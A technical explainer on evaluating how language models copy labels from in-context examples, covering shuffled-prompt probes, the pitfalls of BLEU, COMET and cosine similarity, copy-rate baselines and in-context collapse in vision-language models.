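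Suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the query and the other two inputs have 0.1 each. Suppose also that identical German sentences have a match score of 1 and unrelated ones 0.2. If the model outputs the translation paired with the paraphrase, it scores (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 1.1, or about 0.85. If it outputs the kettle sentence, it scores (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 1.1, or about 0.27.

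A model that ignored the examples and translated the query correctly would also score close to 0.85, because the paraphrase's label is the correct translation. The copy score therefore uses the shuffled context:

```
copy score = mean of  max  match( ŷ(C), yᵢ )
                     i ≠ p
             where C is the shuffled one-similar context
```

Here p is the position of the paraphrase, and yᵢ is now the label beside input i after the shuffle. The formula compares the output with every label except the one beside the paraphrase and keeps the highest value. It excludes that label because repeating it would be matched copying, not blind copying.

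In the shuffled prompt above, the score leaves out the question about Norway. A model that outputs the kettle sentence gets the maximum score, while matched copying gets a low one. The correct translation is still among the labels that count, so a model that simply translates well can also get a high copy score.

Malu and colleagues use MiniLM to compare inputs. MiniLM is a small network that turns each sentence into a vector, or list of numbers. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way. In the first two probes, they use COMET to compare outputs. COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation, and it can give a high score to two sentences that express the same thing in different words.

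They chose BLEU for the copy score to measure the copying of actual words. "Meine Sendung ist nicht angekommen." and "Mein Paket ist nicht angekommen." mean nearly the same, and COMET should rate them as close. BLEU gives only partial credit because the first two words differ. It therefore distinguishes a repeated label from a translation in the model's own words better than COMET would, although not completely.

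### Choosing the paraphrase, its position and the number of examples

A paraphrase fails if it is too close to the query, as an exact copy would be, or so far from it that the correct output no longer fits. The second problem is worse for code. For example, requests for "orders over 50 euros" and "orders of at least 50 euros" sound alike but need different database queries.

*SQLStructEval* (2026) tests models that turn questions into the database language SQL, and its procedure is worth reusing. The researchers had a language model paraphrase 200 questions, then checked by hand that each paraphrase kept the requested information, filters, comparisons, sort order and limits. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini's most common query structure changed 46% of the time when the wording changed. Two correct SQL queries can look quite different, so a model's own correct answer may share little text with the planted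 label.

Malu and colleagues compared three models for writing paraphrases, one of them possibly weaker than their usual choice, and their results held up. But they compared the paraphrases used in training and measured accuracy, so anyone running the copy probe should still read a sample of its paraphrases.

The paraphrase's position matters because the copy score ignores the label beside the paraphrase. If the paraphrase comes last, a model that always repeats the last label will output the ignored label, and the score will show little or no copying. With k examples and a random position, the paraphrase comes last in 1/k of prompts, or a third when there are three examples. The tester should record the paraphrase's position and calculate the score separately for each position.

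The examples at the end of a prompt can strongly affect a model's translations. Reversing the translation direction of six of the eight examples lowered XGLM's German-to-English BLEU score from 37.4 to 30.5 when the reversed examples came first, and to 20.7 when they came last.

The position of the block of examples can also affect the output. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the block relative to the instructions and the user's message in ten open models. Predictions and accuracy changed in both summarisation and classification, and outputs were most stable with the examples at the start. A comparison of shuffled and unshuffled prompts should therefore keep the block in the same place.

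With one example, there is nothing to shuffle. Two examples allow one re-pairing, three allow two, four allow nine and five allow 44. Very short prompts are also more sensitive to a bad example. In *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that one noisy, unrelated example could ruin a translation, and that adding more random examples reduced the effect. The tester should use the same number of examples for every model in the comparison, because the highest of several similarities tends to rise with the number of labels, even when no model is copying.

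Repeating the shuffle makes the score depend less on one lucky or unlucky prompt. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy depends on the prompt by testing 15 models on ordinary prompts, using ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Accuracy typically varied by about 2.0 percentage points between orders of the same set and by 2.3 points between sets. On maths problems with free-form answers, the choice of examples mattered 46% more than their order. So for text generation, drawing new examples is likely to be more useful than reordering the old ones.

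In that experiment, one set of examples served all 500 test questions, so a good or bad set shifted the whole result. Drawing new examples for every query avoids this. It also makes a large number of shuffles per query less important. Suppose the copy score varies between queries with variance q, and between contexts for the same query with variance c. The average over n queries, with m contexts each, then has the variance

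```
q/n + c/(n·m)
```

When the total number of runs, n·m, is fixed, using more queries shrinks the first part and leaves the second unchanged. If q and c are both 400, a standard deviation of 20 BLEU points each, then 1,000 runs give a standard error of about 1.5 points with 200 queries and five contexts per query, and about 0.9 with 1,000 queries and one context per query. A tester with plenty of queries should use a new one for every run.

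Repeated shuffles of the same query can still help reveal matched copying. If the tester keeps the query and the examples but changes how they are re-paired, a model that does matched copying will output whichever sentence is now paired with the paraphrase. This change in output is much better evidence than a low average copy score.

### No model meets such prompts in use

One objection to shuffling is that deployed models never receive shuffled contexts, so a model's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real prompts. The shop's store may contain a few bad translations, but its software would never build a prompt in which every translation is paired with the wrong sentence. XGLM's collapse lends this objection some support, because mismatched examples apparently left the model unable to translate at all.

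The same problem arises when researchers delete words from a text to see which ones a model relies on, since the damaged text is unlike anything in the model's training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) deals with this by including such texts in training, which made models much more robust to them. That remedy would not work here, because a model trained to give correct answers to shuffled prompts would learn to rely less on the pairing of inputs and labels, and the training would change the tendency that the tester wants to measure.

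Malu and colleagues reply that the probe is a stress test, like loading a bridge far beyond normal traffic to find out how it fails, and isn't meant to predict ordinary behavior. On this reading, the shuffled context puts the similarity of the inputs in conflict with everything else the model might use, and the score measures which has more influence on the model's answer.

The reply is fair, but it limits what a tester can claim. The tester can compare models. If two models receive the same shuffled prompts and one repeats unrelated labels much more often, that model is more prone to blind copying under this kind of conflict. The tester can also make claims about what a model is able to do. If the output keeps following the label beside the paraphrase, wherever the paraphrase appears and whatever that label is, the model must be comparing inputs. This conclusion holds even though the prompts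 are artificial.

The reply doesn't show how often the model copies blindly in normal use. A low copy score doesn't show that a model isn't copying blindly unless its outputs are still sensible German, because a broken model that writes nonsense won't match any label either.

A milder version of the test would answer part of the objection. In a prompt with five examples, the tester could swap the paraphrase's translation with one other and leave the remaining three pairs correct. The prompt would then look like one from a real store that contains a mistake. XGLM's results suggest that a model may translate much better with this prompt than with a full shuffle. With the first four of eight examples reversed, its German-to-English score was 36.6, almost as high as with none reversed, but with all eight reversed it was 3.4. Reversed pairs are a different fault from mismatched ones, so the tester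 would need to check that translation quality stays high in the milder test too. If a model that copies unrelated labels under the full shuffle also does so under the milder one, the artificial prompt is a less likely explanation for the copying.

To estimate how often a model copies blindly in use, the shop has to look at ordinary prompts. It could search its logs for translations that nearly repeat the label of an example in the prompt, even though that example's input has little in common with the sentence being translated. The Tamil sentence about Abu Ghraib that Malu and colleagues found is one such translation.

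## How similarity and word-overlap scores mislead

Malu and colleagues' three scores depend on two measures of similarity, one for inputs and one for outputs. A score can mislead because of its formula or because of the similarity measures it uses. The formulas are easier to check, because you can calculate the score a model would get if it always used the same strategy.

### What pure strategies would earn

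Suppose a prompt holds five examples, and the input of one is a paraphrase of the query. The paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the query, and the other four inputs have 0.1 each. COMET gives identical outputs a score of 1 and unrelated outputs 0.4. BLEU overlap runs from 0 to 1, and unrelated sentences score 0.05. The model's own translation is good, with a COMET similarity of 0.9 to the correct output and a BLEU overlap of 0.35. The values below are calculated from the published formulas, not measured by Malu and colleagues.

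| Strategy | In-weights score | In-context score | Copy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from weights | 1 | 0.746 | 0.35 |
| Label-constrained recall | 0.4 | 0.815 | 1 |
| Matched copying | 0.4 | 0.815 | 0.05 |
| Blind copying of a random label | 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.81 |
| The same sentence every time | 1 | 0.400 | 0.05 |

The copy score of 0.35 for recall is the most serious problem. This model ignores the prompt, so it should score no higher than the floor, which is the score when no copying occurs. But the score still counts the correct output among the labels, and a good translation overlaps with it, so the copy score rises as the model translates better. A model that copied blindly on 39% of queries and used matched copying on the rest would also score 0.35.

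Blind copying can't score 1 either. The score leaves out the label beside the paraphrase, and a model that copies each of the k labels equally often will copy that one on 1/k of queries. It therefore reaches full similarity on only (k − 1)/k of queries, or two thirds with three examples and four fifths with five.

The floor also depends on the number of examples, because the score keeps the highest of several similarities. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of sharing a stock phrase with an unrelated output, which gives an overlap of 0.3, and otherwise has an overlap of 0. With m labels that count, the average maximum is 0.3 × (1 − 0.9ᵐ). That is 0.06 for a prompt with three examples, 0.10 for five and 0.18 for ten, even though the model never copies.

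The in-context score hardly separates recall from matched copying:

```
matched copying:     (0.9 × 1   + 4 × 0.1 × 0.4) / 1.3           = 0.815
correct recall:      (0.9 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.4) / 1.3           = 0.746
an unrelated label:  (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.4) / 1.3 = 0.446
```

The gap between the first two is only 0.07. If a model ignores its examples but learns to translate better, and the similarity between its output and the correct one rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its in-context score rises by 0.14. A rise in this score during training could therefore come entirely from better stored knowledge.

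A model can get a perfect in-weights score by giving the same reply to every message. If it always answers "Vielen Dank für Ihre Nachricht." ("Thank you for your message"), its output is the same with and without examples. Its copy score is also near zero, so on these two scores it looks like a model that has learned the task and never copies. Only its in-context score of 0.4 suggests that something is wrong.

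If two models are given the same prompts, comparing their scores cancels out any score floor that is the same for both, but leaves differences in translation quality.

### BLEU on single sentences

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed the measure to compare a translation with one or more human translations. Here, the label takes the place of the human translation. For each length n from one to four words, pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the label. Repetition earns no extra credit. The output "the the the the the the the" matches "The cat is on the mat" on only two of its seven words, because the label contains "the" twice. The score combines the four shares:

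```
BLEU = BP × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)
BP   = 1            if c > r
       e^(1 − r/c)  otherwise
```

Here c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the label. The brevity penalty, BP, lowers the score of outputs that are too short.

BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets, where the counts come from hundreds of sentences, and warned that scores on single sentences often differ from human judgments. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* also describes BLEU as a measure for whole collections of text and says it can't be split into scores for individual sentences. The copy score needs scores for individual sentences because it looks for the label closest to each output.

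The main difficulty is that one zero among the four shares makes the whole score zero. Researchers avoid this with smoothing, which replaces zeros with small values. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven methods. Two of them give these results on the shop's translations, with punctuation marks counted as words:

| Output and label | No smoothing | Zero matches become 0.1 | Add one to the counts for n = 2 to 4 |
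|---|---|---|---|
| "Meine Sendung ist nicht angekommen." and "Mein Paket ist nicht angekommen." | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| "Liefern Sie auch nach Norwegen?" and "Liefern Sie nach Norwegen?" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| "Der Wasserkocher ist undicht." and "Mein Paket ist nicht angekommen." | 0 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first row, the model translated the query in its own words, and in the second it repeated a label and added one word. All three versions of BLEU score the translation higher than the copy. Without smoothing, the copy scores zero because the extra word breaks every four-word sequence.

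The sentences in the third row share only "ist" and the full stop, yet they score 0.23, almost entirely because smoothing adds one to the counts. This inflates the scores of short outputs most, because they contain few sequences and one extra match is a large share of them. Chen and Cherry designed one of their methods to reduce this inflation. Scores also depend on how the software handles punctuation. If it leaves the full stop attached to "angekommen", the first row's unsmoothed score falls from 0.51 to zero.

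Smoothing matters little for BLEU's usual purpose. In Chen and Cherry's tests, every smoothing method improved agreement with human judgments of single sentences, but the ranking of translation systems hardly changed. The copy score is more sensitive to smoothing because testers also care how far it lies above its floor. A published value means little without the smoothing method and tokenization rule. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) lists several BLEU variants that researchers had used for the same task.

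BLEU's original tests also suggest that more labels would raise the floor. A human translator scored 0.2571 against two reference translations and 0.3468 against four. BLEU pools matches across references, whereas the copy score takes the closest label, but in both cases having more references or labels gives an output more chances to match. Copy scores from prompts with three examples are therefore not comparable with those from prompts with ten.

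BLEU also measures meaning poorly. As Google Cloud notes, leaving out "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, though only one word is missing. This matters little if the tester only wants to know which words the model repeated, but it is a problem when someone takes high overlap as a sign that the answer is right.

### Two queries that differ only in a constant

Database queries are an extreme case of this. Malu and colleagues made near-duplicates for their SQL task by changing only a literal value, such as a name or number, and then writing a question to fit. One pair asks whether molecules TR183 and KAC16 cause cancer:

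```
SELECT T.label FROM molecule AS T WHERE T.molecule_id = 'TR183'
SELECT T.label FROM molecule AS T WHERE T.molecule_id = 'KAC16'
```

Each query has ten words when split at the spaces, and only the last word differs. The shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences are therefore 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7. Their product is 0.6, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.88.

Suppose the user asks about TR183 and the KAC16 query is one of the labels that count. If the model writes the correct query, its copy score is at least 0.88, even if it copied nothing. If it writes TR138 by mistake, the answer is wrong but the score is still 0.88. If it repeats the KAC16 query, the score is 1. The overlap is high in all three cases, and the correct answer has the same score as the one with the mistyped molecule.

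If two texts share a beginning but have completely different endings of fixed length, their BLEU score approaches 1 as the shared beginning grows, however wrong one of the endings is (Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues, 2025, *Excision Score*). The paper also cites an earlier benchmark on updating factual texts, where a system that returned the old text unchanged scored 77.4 out of 100 on ROUGE, another word-overlap measure.

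Their remedy is to align the original text with the two revisions, cut out whatever all three share and compare the rest. On a set of programming repairs, the resulting score correlated with test results more than 21% more strongly than BLEU did. A tester could adapt this by cutting out the words common to all the SQL labels. In the example, only "TR183" and "KAC16" would remain, and they don't match.

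*CrystalBLEU*, a version of BLEU for code, doesn't need an original text. It ignores the most frequent word sequences in a large collection of code, because unrelated programs share them. This lowers the scores of unrelated programs, but it doesn't make CrystalBLEU a test of correctness. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) examined CrystalBLEU, another overlap measure and two neural measures. According to Ebrahim and Joy's summary of the results in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026), all four did much worse on programs that look alike but behave differently, and on programs that look different but behave alike.

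In their own experiments, Ebrahim and Joy scored pairs of Java programs in which the plagiarist had changed anything from the spacing to the decision logic. Five code measures and two plagiarism detectors all detected copies with cosmetic changes most easily and did worse once the plagiarist had reorganised the functions. CrystalBLEU did comparatively well on the most heavily altered programs. Word-overlap scores would probably miss copied labels in much the same way if a language model reworded them.

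Most benchmarks check an SQL answer by running it and comparing the result with that of the reference query. This avoids the main fault of exact matching, which, as *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out, gives no credit to a query that differs from the reference only in the order of its conditions. But *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) warns that queries with different meanings can return the same result. For example, if both molecules cause cancer, the copied KAC16 query returns the right answer to the question about TR183.

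*Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) makes a related point about two common benchmarks that run each query on only one set of data. Running the queries on several versions of the database, with different labels for the molecules, would expose many such errors. In this task, checking that the molecule in the output is the one in the question is even simpler.

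### COMET's floor and its blind spots

COMET takes a source sentence, a translation and a reference translation, and predicts how people would rate the translation. Malu and colleagues' formulas compare only two texts, so anyone repeating the work has to specify which output is the reference and which sentence is the source. Because COMET predicts a rating, identical outputs may not score exactly 1, the value assumed in the table of pure strategies.

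The table's value of 0.4 for unrelated outputs is realistic. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced a system's translations with random human-written sentences in the target language. For English to German, the average score was 0.373, compared with 0.837 for the real translations. Across the language pairs they tested, fluent but unrelated sentences averaged between 0.33 and 0.47, and empty outputs between 0.32 and 0.39. A blindly copied label is also a fluent, unrelated sentence, so it should score well above zero too.

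Translations in the wrong language could score even higher. Russian translations scored 0.807 where Ukrainian was required, close to the 0.832 for real Ukrainian. If the examples caused a model to switch from one of these languages to the other, its in-weights score might barely change.

Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving a score of zero to empty outputs and outputs in the wrong language, and checking the results with a word-overlap measure such as BLEU. They also found that the same German translations scored 0.796 with an obsolete version of the software and 0.837 with a current one. That difference is more than half as large as the gap between recall and matched copying in the worked example.

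COMET can also overlook changed numbers and names. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) had a translation model produce 100 candidates for each sentence, then chose the candidate most similar on average to the others. When they measured similarity with COMET, they sometimes chose a translation with a wrong fact. In one, a musician left a band in 1980, but the year was 1970 in the source and most of the candidates.

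They then checked all the numbers in the chosen translations. With BLEU as the measure, 4.4% were genuine errors, compared with 7.2% and 16.6% for two versions of COMET. Extra training on artificial examples of such errors reduced the weakness but didn't remove it.

Those versions of COMET were from 2020 and 2021, and the method gave them many flawed candidates to choose from. In an earlier test by other researchers, COMET usually preferred a correct translation to one with swapped numbers. The weakness still matters for copying tests, because the closest example may differ from the query only in an order number or an amount. A model that copies that example's label then gets everything right except the number the customer needs.

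### Cosine similarity and the choice of the closest example

The in-context score also uses MiniLM's cosine similarity to weight each label. Such similarity often reflects shared words and topics more than meaning, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues using sentences that differ only in a negation.

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using a different network from MiniLM. One long sentence says that funding "may be available", and another says that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated.

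*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examines a safety check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 changes that altered the meaning. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", with a cosine similarity of 0.9608. The check did worst when "must" became "should" or a quantity changed.

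Word-overlap scores mislead partly because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but can replace nearly every word when they restate it faithfully. In Frias's material, natural reversals shared about 72% of their distinct words with the original, while full restatements shared 6%.

Frias then built sets of pairs in which the number of shared words no longer indicated whether the meanings matched. The results varied widely among nine configurations of such networks. The two best gave a paraphrase a higher similarity than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cosine similarity can therefore reflect negation in principle. But the sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind for each task, and two simple repairs, replacing the network and taking word overlap into account, failed on new material. A tester should try MiniLM on pairs from the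 actual task before relying on it.

An inaccurate similarity value can give the wrong behaviour a higher score. Suppose one of the five examples is "My parcel has arrived." and MiniLM gives it a similarity of 0.95 to the input "My parcel has not arrived." An example that paraphrases the input gets 0.9, and the other three get 0.1 each. If COMET gives the German translations of the first two examples a match of 0.8, copying the wrong translation produces a higher in-context score (0.833) than copying the right one (0.828).

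A good paraphrase can also lower the score. Malu and colleagues told their paraphrasing model to vary the wording and structure considerably. If that reduces the paraphrase's similarity from 0.9 to 0.5, the score for perfect matched copying drops from 0.815 to 0.733, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. The tester wrote the paraphrase and knows where it is, so the simplest solution is to report how well the output matches the paraphrase's label alone, without cosine weights.

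### Repairing the scores

The most important repair is to remove the correct output from the shuffled prompt and put another label from the same task in its place. In the shop's prompt, a sentence about returning shoes can replace it:

```
The kettle leaks. -> Ich möchte die Schuhe zurückgeben.
The package I ordered still isn't here. -> Liefern Sie nach Norwegen?
Do you ship to Norway? -> Der Wasserkocher ist undicht.
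My parcel has not arrived. ->
```

Once the tester removes the correct output from the prompt, a model that translates the query well no longer matches a label just because its translation is correct. In the earlier table, the copy score for recall drops from 0.35 to 0.05, while the score for blind copying stays at 0.81. The tester could instead leave the correct output in the prompt and exclude it from the score, but then two of the five labels wouldn't count, and blind copying would reach full similarity only 60% of the time.

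Removing the correct output from the prompt doesn't solve the SQL problem, because a correct query still shares its template with the other labels. It also makes label-constrained recall look like blind copying, since the model now has to choose one of the wrong labels. The tester can distinguish recall from last-label copying by changing the order and pairing of the labels. A model using label-constrained recall keeps choosing the same sentence, while a model copying the last label outputs whichever label is now last.

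A stricter version uses labels that the model would never produce without seeing them in the prompt. One example is the German for "Order 48213 is waiting in Oslo", because a model is very unlikely to produce that number when translating a message about something else. If "48213" appears in the output, it came from the prompt, even if the model has reworded the rest. Each label needs its own number so that the tester can tell which one the model used. The tester should search for the number directly, because COMET is weak with numbers. However, conspicuous labels may themselves encourage or discourage copying, so the result may not apply to ordinary labels.

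Another fix is to score the model's output without the prompt against the same labels, then subtract that score from the one it gets with the prompt. If the model is only recalling what it learned in training, the difference is zero, as it should be.

If the correct output is still among the labels, though, subtraction can hide blind copying. Blind copying scores 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46, but matched copying scores 0.05 − 0.35 = −0.30, so a model that mixes the two can average zero while copying blindly on 39% of queries. If the tester removes the correct output first, blind copying scores 0.76, while recall and matched copying both score zero.

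Subtracting the no-context score also helps the in-context score, but only if the paraphrase has an unexpected label. When the paraphrase is labeled with the correct output, recall scores zero after subtraction and matched copying scores only 0.07, which random variation could easily hide. When the label is unrelated, the no-context translation matches nothing and scores 0.4. Matched copying scores 0.815, so the difference grows to 0.415.

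The difference left after subtraction also includes any change the examples cause in the model's style or vocabulary, even if the model copies no whole labels.

The tester can also estimate the floor directly by comparing each output with labels from other prompts. Suppose an output has a similarity of 0.30 to the closest label that counts in its own prompt, and its similarity to the closest of four labels from another prompt averages 0.28. Then almost all of the 0.30 comes from the language, the template and the number of comparisons. Zouhar and colleagues' random sentences similarly show how COMET scores fluent text unrelated to the source.

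Each borrowed set must have the same number of labels as the set it replaces, with similar lengths and templates. To test one output, the tester can draw 99 borrowed sets and compare each with the output. Without copying, the prompt's own labels would match the output better than all 99 borrowed sets about once in 100 times, as long as the two kinds of label are otherwise comparable. Often they are not comparable. In a prompt of retrieved examples, the labels are about the same topic as the query, so even an answer produced without copying resembles them more than it resembles labels from elsewhere. The tester should then borrow labels from prompts about similar queries, leaving out any that are correct for the current query.

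### Verbatim matches and copied stretches

Of these repairs, only the numbered labels show which label the model copied. With ordinary labels, the tester can report the share of outputs that exactly match the label in each position, listing the label beside the paraphrase separately. Exact matching finds the clearest cases of copying and needs no smoothing, though it is too strict for judging translation quality.

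Malu and colleagues also give a Lithuanian example. The query was about a list of adverse reactions in clinical trials, but a fine-tuned model returned the translation of "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose," the first of five examples in the prompt. In the Tamil case, the copied sentence was the third. A test that checked only for copies of the last label would have missed both.

Exact matching misses the question about Norway with one added word. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, use two measures that can find such partial copies. A copied fragment is a stretch of the output that also appears in the context. Copy coverage is the share of the output's words that lie in such fragments. Copy density squares the length of each fragment, so long stretches count for more:

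```
copy coverage = (sum of fragment lengths) / (length of the output)
copy density  = (sum of squared fragment lengths) / (length of the output)
```

"Liefern Sie auch nach Norwegen?" has six words, counting the question mark as one, and shares a two-word fragment and a three-word fragment with the original question. Its coverage is 5/6, or 0.83, and its density is (4 + 9)/6, or 2.17. The genuine translation, "Meine Sendung ist nicht angekommen.", shares only "ist" and the full stop with the label about the kettle, so its coverage and density are both 0.33. Density therefore distinguishes the copy much more clearly than coverage does.

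For these scores too, the correct output has to be absent from the prompt. The genuine translation shares a four-word stretch with "Mein Paket ist nicht angekommen.", which gives it a density of 2.67, higher than the actual copy's. Shared templates still inflate the scores of correct answers. The correct SQL query about TR183 has a coverage of 0.9 and a density of 8.1 against the KAC16 query. Density also grows with output length, up to 10 for a complete copy of that query, so it isn't comparable between long and short answers.

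Long and colleagues compare the answer with the whole context. To test for label copying, it is better to compare the answer with each label separately. Otherwise, an answer pieced together from common phrases in five labels could have high coverage without repeating any one label.

They also treat copying as desirable. Their task is answering questions from documents, and across six models' answers to 839 questions, more copying went with fewer unsupported statements. A high density there suggests that the answer stays close to its source, but in the shop's translations, a high density measured against a label for a different message is a sign of blind copying.

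## Measuring copying with counts and probabilities

When the answers come from a short list of labels, a tester can measure copying with the copy rate, which is the share of outputs that match one specified label in the prompt, usually the last. The copy rate avoids the smoothing problems of the similarity-based copy score and doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a company can calculate it from its logs. It has to be compared with the rate expected without copying, because a model that never copies still matches the specified label some of the time.

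### The copy rate without copying

Suppose a task has C classes and each label is equally likely to come last, whatever the query. If a model that ignores the last label outputs class y on a share o(y) of queries, then

```
copy rate = Σ o(y) · (1/C) = 1/C
```

because the shares add up to 1. The shop has three labels, so its floor is one third, even for a model that answers "billing" to every message. Unbalanced labels raise the floor. If 60% of prompts end in "billing" and 20% in each other label, a model that gives its answers in the same proportions matches by luck 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the time.

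A rate r above the floor gives a rough estimate of how often the model copies. If it repeats the last label on a share c of queries and ignores it on the rest, then r = c + (1 − c)/C, so

```
c = (r − 1/C) / (1 − 1/C)
```

With balanced labels, a copy rate of 50% on the shop's task means copying on about 25% of queries.

This calculation fails if the software puts the example nearest to the query last, because that example's label is often right for the query, and so is the model's answer. Suppose that in a two-class task the last label is right 70% of the time and the model is right 80% of the time, independently of the label. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of queries, and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. With only two classes, they also match when both are wrong, so the copy rate is 62% without any copying. The rate can be as high as 90% if the label and the model tend to be wrong on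 the same queries, and it is 50% if they are never wrong together.

Counting only the prompts whose last label is wrong helps a little, because the independent model matches that label on 20% of them, while a model that always copies it matches on all. But the last example is also the nearest, so matched copying scores 100% too. To distinguish the two kinds of copying, the tester has to move the nearest example away from the end.

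### Last label or commonest label

A high copy rate can come from two biases that *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) described in GPT-3. Majority-label bias is a tendency to predict the most common label in the prompt, and recency bias is a tendency to predict labels near the end. Recency bias could outweigh majority-label bias. For example, after three positive examples and a final negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new inputs negative.

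To measure the habits separately, a tester can give the model five examples with two labels and vary both factors. The figures here are invented:

| Commonest label | Last label | Share of outputs that are "billing" |
|---|---|---|
| billing | billing | 80% |
| billing | returns | 45% |
| returns | billing | 60% |
| returns | returns | 25% |

Putting "billing" last adds 35 points whichever label is most common, and making it the most common label adds 20 points whichever label is last. A model with neither bias gives the same share in every row. All four rows need the same queries. They also need several sets of examples, because changing the most common label means replacing an example.

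Some researchers vary only the balance of labels in the prompt. *BiasICL* (2025) measures how a vision-language model's average prediction changes with the share of positive labels. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) does much the same for a language model that judges answers about videos, using the share of answers it accepts. If the examples are in random order, a prompt with more positive labels is also more likely to end in one. Some of the apparent majority-label bias may then be recency bias, unless the tester also controls the last label.

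When the examples are balanced, no label is the most common. The shop can take one balanced prompt and run it three times, with a different label last each time. A model that always gives the same answer matches the last label in one of the three runs, so its copy rate is one third with no sampling error. A model that always copies the last label matches it in all three.

Averages can still hide the effect of order. Gao and Gao measure each prompt's margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong label. Reordering the examples left the average margin unchanged, but on half the prompts it moved the margin by more than one nat, which multiplies or divides the odds by more than 2.7. It therefore helps to report how often the answer changes as well as the average copy rate.

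In a more extreme test, *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six models eight examples with the same label and then asked about inputs from the other class. Accuracy was 12% or less. Label-constrained recall could explain this, since the right label was missing from the prompt. Liu then replaced one of the eight with a correctly labelled example of the other class. Putting this example first had no effect, although the prompt now contained both the right label and an input of the right class. Putting it last raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. Last-label copying predicts this difference, but label-constrained recall and matched copying do not.

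Liu recommends ending prompts with such an example as a defence. However, the accuracy figure covers only queries from the same class as that final example, so a model that had switched to repeating the new last label would also score 100%. Testing queries from the other class would reveal this copying, because the model would get them all wrong.

### The collapse in vision-language models

Mohammad Rostami relied heavily on the copy rate in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, a study of 11 open models that take images and text as input and have 0.5 to 11 billion parameters. Each prompt held some labelled images and then an unlabelled one. The three tasks, which used simple shapes, photographs and clothing, had four classes each. Rostami wrote the labels in three ways:

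- Standard prompts use the usual class names, so a model can answer from the examples or from stored knowledge.
- Shuffled prompts keep those names but re-pair them with the images.
- Remapped prompts give each class an arbitrary word, such as "blorp", so a model can beat 25% only by learning from the examples.

With standard labels, more examples often made the models less accurate. On the photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B was right 94% of the time with no examples, 43% with one, 61% with two, 44% with 16 and 38% with 64. The examples were correctly labelled, and every output was a valid label. The copy rate was 83% with one example and about 35% to 42% with more, compared with a floor of 25%.

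Rostami concludes that nearly all the lost accuracy came from the model repeating the last label. The figures support this only for prompts with one example. For those prompts, a copy rate of 83% implies copying on about 77% of queries. If the model is right on a quarter of those queries and on 94% of the rest, its accuracy should be about 41%, close to the 43% observed. For prompts with more examples, copy rates of 35% to 42% imply copying on 13% to 23% of queries, which would leave accuracy at 78% to 85%. The model scored about 44% to 61%, so something else caused most of the loss.

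Even the one-example result is ambiguous, because the single label is at once the first, the last and the most common, and it is also the only option for label-constrained recall. With more examples, shuffling hardly changed Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy, which is evidence against matched copying but not against copying the last label.

The remapped prompts separate a model's ability to keep an existing skill when given examples from its ability to learn something new from them. The table compares accuracy on the photographs with no examples to accuracy with 16 examples for the two Qwen2-VL models and 8 for the others.

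| Model | Standard labels | Remapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 94% → 44% | 28% → 35% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 80% → 73% | 28% → 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96% → 79% | 32% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 96% | 24% → 61% |

SmolVLM-2B kept most of its skill but learned almost nothing from its examples, so stable accuracy is not evidence that a model uses them. The two 7-billion-parameter models mostly kept the skill and also learned the new words. The boundaries between these categories are loose, since Rostami counts Qwen2-VL-7B as resistant to the collapse even though it lost 17 points. Small differences are also unreliable because each figure comes from runs of 25 queries, and a single run of that size has a standard error of about 10 points when accuracy is near 50%.

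Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, showed the opposite pattern to SmolVLM-2B. Its accuracy with standard labels fell from 88% to 12% with four examples before partly recovering, yet it did learn the remapped words. Copying the last label can't explain the 12%, because it would be right a quarter of the time. Rostami noted that the commercial models gave wordy answers, and used a stricter prompt asking for one-word answers in the remapped test, so part of the drop with standard labels may come from the format of the model's answers.

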